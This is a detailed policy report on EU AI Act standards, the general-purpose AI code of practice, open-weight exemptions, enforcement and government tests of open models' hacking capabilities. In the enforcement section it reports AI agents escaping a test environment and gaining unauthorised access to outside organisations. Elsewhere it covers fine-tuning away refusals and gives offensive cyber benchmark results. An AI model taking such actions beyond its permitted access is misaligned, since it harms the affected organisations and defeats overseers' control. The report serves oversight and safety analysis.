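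The public enquiry opened on 30 October 2025. At this stage national bodies circulate the draft, collect comments from anyone interested and vote. CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, a law firm's guide, gives 27 December as the closing date, while Smith's timeline has the phase ending in January. DIN published the German translation on 20 February 2026 and took comments until 20 April.

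A formal approval vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026). CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard's publication on 30 July. National members must adopt a European standard as their own and withdraw any conflicting national standard.

The Commission then had to decide whether the text fitted the law. It can hire outside consultants to review standards, but for the AI Act it chose to rely on its AI Office, with support from its research centre. Under the reviewers' checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and it should not interpret the law or repeat it unsuitably. Its requirements should also apply to the product and not to the company's competence or resources. That criterion suits EN 18286 badly because quality management is about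 the company. The Act requires quality management, so the Commission can hardly have applied the criterion literally.

Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, a policy database entry, lists EN 18286 as in force since 14 October 2026, after its citation in the Official Journal. That was 41 months after the first request. A company that follows the standard is now presumed to meet the Act's quality management requirements, but not its requirements on accuracy, cybersecurity or other matters. The European Parliament or a member state can still object to the standard, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the citation.

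### From a legal duty to a clause an auditor can check

Article 15 of the AI Act requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate level of accuracy". An auditor cannot check that directly, because people can disagree about what is appropriate. A standard therefore has to break the requirement into steps that produce evidence the auditor can check.

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. First it has to define an error, for instance the rejection of an applicant whom trained recruiters would have interviewed. Before testing, it sets limits and writes down its reasons for them. For example, the software may reject at most 5% of qualified applicants, and no group's rate may be more than two percentage points above the overall rate. The company then tests the software on applications that were not in the training data, records the results and declares them in the instructions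 for customers. It repeats the test after every significant change.

In the test, the software rejects 90 of 2,000 qualified applicants, or 4.5%, which is within the limit. But it rejects 16 of the 200 applicants over 55, or 8%. The software fails because this is 3.5 points above the overall rate. An auditor can check each step in the files and rerun the test.

This procedure doesn't show that 5% was the right limit. A standard for every industry can hardly set one number, because an error rate that is tolerable for ranking applicants would be unacceptable in a medical device. The company chooses the limit, and the standard can require it to do so openly, in advance and with reasons.

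EN 18286 deals with the organisation around such tests. As CMS notes, it redefines "quality" as compliance with the law and protection of health, safety and fundamental rights, where an ordinary quality standard would aim at satisfied customers. Article 17 of the Act lists thirteen things that a provider's quality management system must cover. For four of them, an auditor could ask the recruitment company for evidence like this:

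| Duty in Article 17 | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| Procedures for managing changes to the system | A log of model updates, with a signed assessment of each one before its release |
| Tests before, during and after development, at stated intervals | The test plan, with dates and results |
| Procedures for reporting serious incidents | The written procedure, and the file on one complaint from arrival to decision |
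| A framework of responsibilities for managers and staff | The name of the person who answers for each duty |

A notified body also monitors an approved quality system and assesses any changes to it. However, the Act does not require the recruitment company to hire a notified body. For most of the sensitive uses the Act lists, apart from biometrics, the provider does the assessment itself, and the authorities may inspect its work later.

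### Why ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, in December 2023, before work on EN 18286 began. Companies can have an outside auditor certify that they follow it, and Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate. The Commission examined the standard and ruled it unsuitable for Article 17, although adopting it would have saved the EU time.

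The Commission objected mainly to how ISO/IEC 42001 treats risk. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the AI Act defines it as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. If the recruitment software wrongly rejects older applicants and no customer notices, the risk to the company's objectives may be small, even though the applicants lose their chance of a job.

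ISO/IEC 42001 also leaves the company to set its own AI policy and objectives, assess its risks and choose measures from a list, with reasons for any it leaves out. The auditor checks that the company has this system and follows it. The certificate therefore does not show that any particular model is safe. A certified developer could still publish the weights of a dangerous model if its own procedures allowed the release.

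EN 18286 does not certify models as safe either, but it does tie the company's procedures to legal duties for each high-risk system, so the company can't set the objectives entirely by itself.

### The missed deadlines and the measures to speed up drafting

The Commission's first request set a deadline of 30 April 2025 for all the standards. That month the chair of JTC 21, Sebastian Hallensleben, said the work would continue into 2026. The high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, so companies could expect to have only months to implement the standards.

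In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called exceptional measures to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish the six most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive the drafts "for information and final comments". If the public enquiry on a draft was positive, members could skip the formal vote.

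This saved time but reduced scrutiny. When members skip the vote, JTC 21 deals with comments from the enquiry only in the next version of the standard. If a consumer group found a serious gap during the enquiry, companies might therefore start to rely on the flawed version before anyone corrected it. EN 18286 was further along than most of the drafts and apparently still went through a formal vote. The cybersecurity draft was at an earlier stage, and the Slovenian edition in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* (2026) is dated July 2026.

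### The Digital Omnibus

Companies used the missing standards as an argument for postponing the law. In June 2025 CCIA Europe, a trade group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, asked the EU to "stop the clock". A week later the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the open-weight developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The next day, a Commission spokesman ruled out any pause. By October, LexisNexis' *EU Commission to publish AI Act guidance on interplay with GDPR* (2025) was reporting that the delays to standards had added to the calls for a pause.

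The Commission changed its mind in November 2025 and proposed a delay in the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act. Under the proposal, the high-risk requirements would have started to apply some months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support were ready, with a final date in case they never were. Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates:

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
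|---|---|---|
| Sensitive uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The final text, Regulation 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the original dates. In its recitals, the legislators blamed the late standards and the lack of common specifications and guidance. They also blamed member states for being slow to set up enforcement authorities.

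Fixed dates were the better choice. Under the Commission's proposal, each month that JTC 21 lost could have postponed the law by another month, up to the final date, and companies that wanted a delay could sit on the committee. No evidence has emerged that anyone slowed the drafting on purpose, but a rule that rewarded doing so would have been unwise.

The companies got less than they had asked for. The delay was sixteen months for sensitive uses and twelve for products, and the dates for general-purpose models' duties did not change. But providers benefit from an exemption for systems already on the market. A recruitment tool that goes on sale in November 2027 can stay on sale without meeting the requirements until its design changes significantly. The exemption may not last long for software that companies update every few months. Providers of systems for public authorities have to comply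 by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The Omnibus also affects open-weight models. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban can cover a general image generator if users can foreseeably make such material without "significant technical modification" and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. The legislators added that the right response to misuse depends partly on how the provider distributes the system, for example as an open-source release. It is unclear whether the developer of an open model is responsible when someone removes its safeguards by fine-tuning, a case that California's SB 1047 expressly covered.

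Another provision could be awkward for developers of open models. A company that builds a high-risk system and the supplier of the AI model inside it must agree in writing on the information and technical access the company needs. The Act exempts people who publish free and open-source tools other than general-purpose models. The Omnibus made breaches of this duty punishable by a fine. Developers can't sign a separate contract with everyone who downloads their weights, though standard licence terms might be enough.

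### Who writes the standards

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman about the work of JTC 21, as the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI standards process faces probe* (2025) reported. The group argued that large technology companies dominated the committee. It wanted the Commission to make public the experts' employers, the clients of any consultants and the meeting minutes.

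*Bias Baked In*, a January 2025 report by Corporate Europe Observatory, identified 143 members of the committee and attributed 55% of them to companies or consultancies. Such a count is difficult for an outsider because the online platform of CEN and CENELEC shows which national body appointed an expert but not who employs the expert. A consultant may work for a technology company, a ministry or no particular client. A list of members also doesn't show who wrote the text and who rarely attended.

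The Commission cited a different figure, from a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group on inclusiveness, led by the European Trade Union Confederation, sent to the experts in March 2025. In the results, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. This figure and the 55% cannot both be correct if the two counts covered the same people and classified them in the same way. Some of the independents may be consultants, and companies' experts may have been less likely to answer. The results are on a members-only platform, so outsiders cannot check them.

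Neither figure measures how much work each side can do. A large company can pay an engineer to attend meetings for years. The EU gives four organisations a total of about €4.2 million a year to represent small firms, consumers, workers and the environment in standards work across all fields, including AI. The environmental organisation, ECOS, mostly follows the AI work without joining the technical discussions. The Commission accepts that long procedures, the cost of taking part and a lack of specialist skills remain obstacles. Even reading a draft can cost money, as DIN charges at least €149.80 for its edition of the draft of EN 18286.

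Still, groups from outside big business have had some influence. Small Business Standards leads the working group on quality management, risk management and conformity assessment, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) notes that ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Commission proposed changes to the whole European standards system to make it faster and give smaller companies a larger role.

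The Commission defended the companies' role by arguing that most people who understand AI systems well enough to turn legal requirements into specifications work in industry. It added that companies are also the main users of the specifications. Corporate Europe Observatory wanted rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission objected that this would exclude anyone who works for a provider of AI systems.

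This is a good argument for letting companies take part, but not for keeping their names secret, because an expert could disclose an employer and stay on the committee. The CEN and CENELEC code of conduct currently forbids participants who use information from meetings to reveal other participants' identities or employers, unless this is in the official minutes or the others agree.

### Value judgements and public access

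The committee's standards cover technical questions, such as the format of a log file, but also the Act's requirements that providers reduce risks until what remains is "acceptable" and look for biases that could lead to discrimination. Companies' share of the seats therefore matters more than it would if the committee settled only technical questions. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius warned in 2021, in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, that much of the real rule-making would take place in standards bodies, which had little experience of fundamental rights.

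The Commission answers that legislators have already made the political choices and that its reviewers reject standards that reinterpret the law. This is only partly convincing, because nobody can turn "acceptable" or "appropriate" into a test without interpreting it. If the committee sets a limit for the recruitment software, a private body decides how many qualified people may lose a chance of a job, and if it leaves the limit open, the company decides. Common specifications would at least let a public authority decide, but the Commission would need the same technical knowledge to write them.

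People can criticise such decisions only if they can read them, but CEN and CENELEC's members charge for copies of their standards. The American campaigner Carl Malamud challenged this practice through Public.Resource.Org. Together with the Irish group Right to Know, it asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, most of them on the safety of toys. The Commission refused, and on 5 March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against the Commission because harmonised standards form part of EU law and the public has an overriding interest in free access to the law.

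The Commission holds that a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited in the Official Journal, and that the Malamud ruling therefore does not apply to drafts, minutes or experts' contributions. It says it must refuse requests for such papers because disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. On this reading, the ruling has covered EN 18286 since October 2026, and anyone can ask the Commission for a copy.

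The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not satisfied with this answer. The Commission had treated the question of minutes and lists of participants as settled, but in an April 2026 letter to the Commission's president, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Anjinho pointed out that the Court had taken no position on either.

Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account, and its review of finished standards was meaningful. Anjinho still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open, and made a series of non-binding suggestions.

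## 2023 to 2026: the EU's rules for general-purpose models and who signed its code

Thirteen independent experts wrote the code of practice for general-purpose models in under a year. The duties behind the code were added late to the AI Act, since the Commission's 2021 proposal did not cover such models. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the European Parliament wanted binding rules for them. France, Germany and Italy preferred self-regulation, after lobbying that involved a former French minister with a stake in Mistral. In December 2023, negotiators agreed on light duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for the most capable.

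### What the open-source exemption covers

The European Commission's *Learn more about guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* gives a rough test for what counts as general-purpose. The developer must have used more than 10²³ operations to train the model, and the model must be able to generate language, or images or video from text. Even Llama 3 8B, small enough for a good home computer, passes this test. The Act calls whoever develops such a model and puts it on the EU market its provider. The provider's duties depend on how it releases the model and how capable the model is:

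| Duty | Closed model | Open-source model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
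| Evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft | No | No | Yes |

The exemption is based on the assumption that publication already gives outsiders much of the information the documentation would contain. The weights do not show what data a developer trained the model on, so the two duties related to training data still apply.

To qualify, a provider must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. It does not have to publish the training data or code, so the Act's criteria for open source are much looser than the Open Source Initiative's. The Act is stricter about licences. Anyone must be free to use, change and pass on the model. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* explains that a provider loses the exemption if it charges for commercial use. A provider also loses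 it by collecting users' personal data in return for access, unless it does so only for security. The Commission's guidelines also rule out research-only licences and restrictions that apply above a certain number of users.

DeepSeek's MIT licence and the Apache licence of OpenAI's gpt-oss meet these conditions. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 probably does not, because large hosting companies need a separate agreement. Meta's Llama licences have the same problem, because very large companies need a separate licence. Moonshot and Meta may therefore have to give the EU full documentation for models that most people would call open.

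Models with systemic risk do not qualify for the exemption, whatever their licence. Legislators reasoned that being open about a dangerous model does not reduce the danger. They also wanted developers to notify the Commission early if they planned to release such a model openly, because problems are harder to correct once the weights are public.

### The threshold of 10²⁵ operations

Under the Act, a model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, counting later training and generating synthetic training data. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission decides.

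The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. DeepSeek-V3 took about a third of the threshold compute, so the presumption did not apply to it, but the Commission could still designate it.

Legislators chose the threshold in 2023, and it is now outdated. The Act requires the Commission to amend it when technical progress makes this necessary. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review among the Commission's priorities for 2026. But Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported in April that the Commission had not committed to a change, although experts and governments had asked for one and tens of models were about to pass the threshold.

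The threshold affects open developers more than closed ones, because open developers lose an exemption if they cross it. If it stays where it is, a company could face the full safety duties for publishing a model weaker than others that anyone can already download. That makes little sense in terms of marginal risk. But a higher threshold would also lift those duties from dangerous models just because they are no longer the most capable.

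### When a modifier becomes a provider

Someone who fine-tunes a model becomes the provider of a new model only if the change is significant. The Commission usually tests this by whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier does not know that figure, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the new provider's duties cover only the modification.

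For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the training compute is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, more than most companies have used to train any model. By the usual rule of thumb, fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens takes about 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly a fifty-thousandth of that. So a law firm that adapts the model to its own documents takes on no new duties as a provider, and neither does someone who fine-tunes it to remove its refusals.

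The one-third threshold protects small companies, but it measures how much work went into a change, not how dangerous the change is. The threshold is only indicative. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes the underlying question as whether the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk have changed significantly, which officials assess case by case. In principle, the Commission could use that question to pursue the maker of a dangerous version that took little work to make. The Commission's *General FAQ* gives little sign that it wants to, since the FAQ describes the one-third figure as the point at which a modifier becomes a provider.

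A company can also become responsible for a model without changing it. If the developer clearly excludes the EU from its licence and another company builds the model into a product for the EU market, the guidelines treat the second company as the model's provider. This is a practical problem because Meta's licence for Llama 4 withheld its rights from people and companies based in the EU.

### How the experts wrote the code

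The 13 experts began work in September 2024 and took input from more than 1,000 companies, academics, civil society groups and others, according to Portugal Global's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. They published three drafts and finished on 10 July 2025, after missing a May target. The large developers had separate workshops with the experts, which Corporate Europe Observatory criticised as privileged access. Even so, the public knew who was writing the code and could read every draft for free, neither of which is true of the standards that JTC 21 writes.

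The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only providers of models with systemic risk need the safety chapter, which takes them through these steps:

1. The provider writes a framework that sets out levels of risk, the tests that show when a model has reached each level, and what the company will do then. It reviews the framework at least once a year.
2. For each model, it lists the systemic risks. It always includes CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control and harmful manipulation, and looks for others.
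3. It tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, and in most cases brings in independent outside evaluators.
4. It compares the results with its own levels, leaves a margin for error and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it is not, the provider must add safeguards, or hold back or withdraw the model.
5. It protects the weights from theft, by outsiders or by its own staff.
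6. It sends the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models, a report on the model by the time of release, or in some cases up to 15 working days later.
7. It monitors the model after release and reports serious incidents. The deadline runs from two days for a major disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health.

The provider must also assign responsibility inside the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the risk owners, and providing assurance. For instance, if one manager decides how to reduce the risk of cyberattacks, someone else should check whether the measures work.

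As with EN 18286, the company sets the limit it judges itself by. The AI Office can question that limit, but the code contains no numerical limit for the Office to enforce.

### What a signatory gains

Signatories can follow the code to show that they comply with the Act. The European Commission says in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that this involves less administrative work and gives more legal certainty than proving compliance in another way. Signatories also meet in a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to discuss how to apply the code. The Commission must take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine, and it has warned that companies outside the code may receive more requests for information.

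Signing the code does not give a provider the presumption of conformity that following a harmonised standard does. The code is voluntary, but a company that refuses to sign still has the same duties under the Act. Paul Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* quotes the code's statement that it helps providers meet existing obligations "without creating new ones".

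### Duties that are hard to meet after open release

Some of the code's requirements suit open weights well. The duty to protect weights from theft ends when the provider publishes them, and it never applies to a model less capable than one already available for download, an exemption much like the one in the American diffusion rule. Closed developers often find it awkward to give outside evaluators access, but this is easy when anyone can download the weights.

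Safeguards are a harder problem because the code calls for them to suit the way the provider distributes the model and to withstand attempts to remove them, including by fine-tuning. Trained refusals do not meet that standard. An open developer would have to show that its model is acceptably safe without them, for instance because the training data left out dangerous material or because the model is not capable enough to do serious harm. OpenAI tried to show that gpt-oss was not capable enough by fine-tuning it as an attacker might.

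Monitoring also works differently, because Mistral cannot see how a bank uses Large 4 on the bank's own computers. The code suggests substitutes, such as watching public forums, software repositories and known malware, and asking companies that use the model for reports. These may reveal widespread abuse but are unlikely to reveal misuse by one careful user.

Removal is the most difficult case for open-weight models. Under the Act, withdrawing an AI system means stopping its further supply, while recalling it means getting back or disabling copies that users already have. A developer can partly withdraw open weights but cannot recall them. The code's best measure for this problem is staged release, in which the developer offers the model first through an API and later, if nothing alarming happens, as a download.

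Developers of open models therefore have to do most of the compliance work before release. The rules don't ban open weights, and the extra work may be small for a model with modest capabilities, but the developer of a model near the frontier has to get that work right the first time.

### Who signed and why

Kroet (2025) reported 26 initial signatories on 1 August 2025. The Commission's list includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral, Amazon and Microsoft. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Neither Meta nor any Chinese developer is on the list, so the companies behind most of the strongest open-weight models have not signed the code.

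Anthropic endorsed the code most warmly, saying it matched principles of transparency and accountability that the company already supported, and compared the safety chapter to its own policy. OpenAI presented its signature as part of a commitment to Europe, where it also wanted to sell services and help build data centres. It urged the EU to simplify its rules. Google signed, but its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that departures from EU copyright law, slow approvals or the exposure of trade secrets could hold back European AI. Mistral agreed to sign within about two weeks of joining other European companies in asking for a two-year pause in the rules.

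Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced that Meta would not sign the code, writing that it created legal uncertainties and included "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". xAI supported the safety chapter but called other parts of the Act and the code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and described the copyright provisions as overreach.

Kaplan had a point that the code goes beyond the Act. The Act requires evaluation and adversarial testing but does not expressly require outside evaluators, and it requires a copyright policy but does not mention the code's measures against infringing output. However, the Act's duties are so general that any useful guide to them would have to add detail. The Commission replied, correctly, that nobody has to sign and that Meta could comply in its own way, though Meta would then have to persuade the AI Office without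 an agreed method.

Other critics found the code too weak. Groups representing authors, musicians and publishers said it failed to protect their rights. The Future Society, a think tank, objected that the AI Office could receive the safety report only after a model was on the market. Its director at the time, Nicolas Moës, is now vice-chair of the Scientific Panel.

Publishing open weights does not explain well which companies signed the code. Mistral publishes them and signed, while Meta did not sign even after it later moved to closed models. Meta was the largest American publisher of open weights when it refused, and the code is harder for such companies to follow, but Kaplan did not make that argument. Meta also had its own safety policy, adopted that February, so the lack of one does not explain its refusal.

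### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Models already on the market when the duties took effect have until August 2027 to comply, so Meta has longer for Llama 3.1 405B than for Muse Spark. The AI Office can now demand information, examine models, order a provider to reduce risks, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

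The Commission has limited staff for enforcement. Before its new powers began, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). On its page about its enforcement powers, the Commission calls technical discussions with providers its "first tool of choice" and says it will use formal measures only when these are not enough.

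The Commission sent its first formal requests on 24 August. According to Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, it asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent theft, what access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, including some that had not published the required summary of their training data. The safety questions fit closed models better, because a company that has published its weights no longer needs to prevent their theft and has little to report about their use.

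Incidents at two closed developers soon became the main test of the rules. Over the summer, an OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned recalls as a last resort (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

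In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. They had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Both companies had signed the code, so signing does not protect a company from investigation. By early December the Commission had announced no fine or recall.

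It is uncertain whether the Act covers the incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the escaped agents. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may apply even to models a company never releases publicly. The Commission's guidelines support a broad reading because they apply the safety duties throughout a model's life, starting with its main training run. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said on 9 October that the existing rules were adequate for rogue agents.

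The answer matters even more for open-weight models than for the two companies under investigation. If the exemption covers everything a developer does before release, the Commission could learn that a dangerous open model was planned but might have no power to order changes until the model was released and anyone could download it.

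## 2024 to 2026: what tests show about the risks of open-weight models

A government can stop the release of a dangerous open-weight model only if it recognises the danger before anyone can download the weights. Since 2024, researchers have found better ways to test for such dangers. There is now fairly good evidence that the risk from hacking is growing fast, but the evidence on biological weapons is older and much less certain.

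### The marginal-risk framework

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes six steps, adapted from computer security, for assessing marginal risk. It came out five months before NTIA published its advice on open weights. The table applies the steps to two threats. The software column mostly follows the paper's example, and the biology column extends the paper's shorter remarks on biology.

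| Step | Finding flaws in software | Helping a novice make a biological weapon |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Criminals or a state use a model to search programs for flaws | Someone without training uses a model as a tutor |
| 2. Describe the existing risk | Attackers already have automated tools, some of them free | Much of the information is public, but skill and materials are scarce |
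| 3. Describe the existing defences | Companies look for flaws and patch them, and protect networks in several layers | Governments control dangerous materials and watch for outbreaks |
| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | Does the model exploit more flaws than existing tools do? | Do novices get further in a laboratory with the model than with the internet alone? |
| 5. Ask how easily defenders can respond | They can run the same model on their own code | They may need new vaccines or treatments |
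| 6. State uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders keep up with attackers' tools and install patches in time | Laboratory skill remains an obstacle |

In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated detection of software flaws. They judged it considerable for non-consensual sexual images, because anyone could adapt an open image model to depict a particular person. They also examined seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had not covered all the steps needed to assess marginal risk. Two experiments had found that language models gave no significant advantage over the internet in finding information for a biological attack.

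Kapoor and colleagues did not intend the framework to be the only basis for deciding whether to release a model. It leaves out the benefits of release and any danger nobody has thought of yet.

### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

Developers of open models used to test mainly whether the released version refused dangerous requests. An attacker can train the refusals away, so *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) tested what OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b could do without them. It assumed an attacker with expert staff and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

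Further training brought the model's refusal rate close to zero without making it less capable. The team then trained it to be as good as possible at sensitive biology and hacking, and compared it with three Chinese open models and o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below "High" capability. In biology, "High" means a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat.

The altered model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1-0528 with web browsing. It answered written questions well but was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

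The extra training made little difference to hacking performance. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3, and no model, including o3, could get through the simulated networks without hints. Most failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches too soon, and had little to do with security knowledge.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open models. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers reviewed the tests and agreed that the altered model did not reach "High" in either field.

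This was a much better test than counting refusals, though OpenAI was judging its own product. The team did not give the Chinese models the same extra training, but that probably made gpt-oss look riskier by comparison. The choice of o3 as the baseline matters more, because by then OpenAI was already treating a newer closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as "High" in biology. Like Bengio and colleagues, Wallace and colleagues warned against looking only at marginal risk.

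### Government tests of Chinese models

CAISI has tested several Chinese open models for the US government. In its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Moonshot model from November 2025, the comparison with other models depended heavily on the test. Kimi scored 89.3 on a broad test of knowledge, almost the same as the 89.8 of OpenAI's closed GPT-5. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, it scored 40 against GPT-5's 73.5. The older gpt-oss beat Kimi on Cybench but lost to it on CVE-Bench, another hacking test.

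In July 2026, CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), examined the much larger Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network of about 20 computers. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The average ExploitBench score for the American models comes from *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

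| Test | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, overall score | 32.2% | 76.2% on average |
| ExploitBench, flaws that let the model run its own code on the target | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| The Last Ones, average step reached | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| The Last Ones, complete attacks | 1 in 10 attempts | 6 or 7 in 10 attempts for the best models |

Kimi K3 was clearly behind, but it did better than the previous best open model, Z.AI's GLM-5.2, which on average reached only step 11 on the simulated network. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one attempt in ten, which means that a downloadable model could break into a small, badly defended network by itself once someone had given it initial access. The simulation had no defenders trying to stop the attack.

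The American models had their safeguards switched off, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not interfere with the tests, so the table compares what the models can do. A criminal using one of the American services would face filters and monitoring, so the difference in the capabilities available to that person was smaller than the table shows.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, ran Kimi K3 on its own machines. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 was the first open model to solve a task in CyScenarioBench, a set of long, multi-stage attacks. At the end of 2025, no publicly evaluated model of any kind had solved one. Kimi K3 solved no tasks in Irregular's hardest set, which involves research on real targets.

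Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out in October, and Moonshot published the weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compares it with a closed Anthropic model released in June, using new simulated networks with stronger security. According to Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026), Kimi completed the attack on a small company network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 never did. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. Neither model completed the attack on the hardest network, although two newer OpenAI models had.

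Each successful attack with Kimi cost about $42. The model did not refuse any of the tasks, so AISI did not have to trick or alter it.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with a large amount of further training. K3.1 Pro scored 81% on the company's own hacking test, up from 33.3% for K3. A test at release can therefore badly underestimate what the same weights will be able to do a few months later, after more training. So far, only a wealthy company or state could afford training on that scale, but any of them can do it once the weights are public.

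### How far open models trail closed ones

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures the gap in hacking much as Raschka did for general ability, by finding how much earlier a closed model first performed as well as an open one. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026. On 70 short tasks it matched Claude Opus 4.6, from February, so it was four months behind. On longer simulated attacks it matched only Opus 4.5, from November 2025, so it was almost seven months behind.

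| Open models | Test | Time behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Leading models from January to September 2025 | AISI's hacking tests | 6 to 10 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI's short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI's short tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months |
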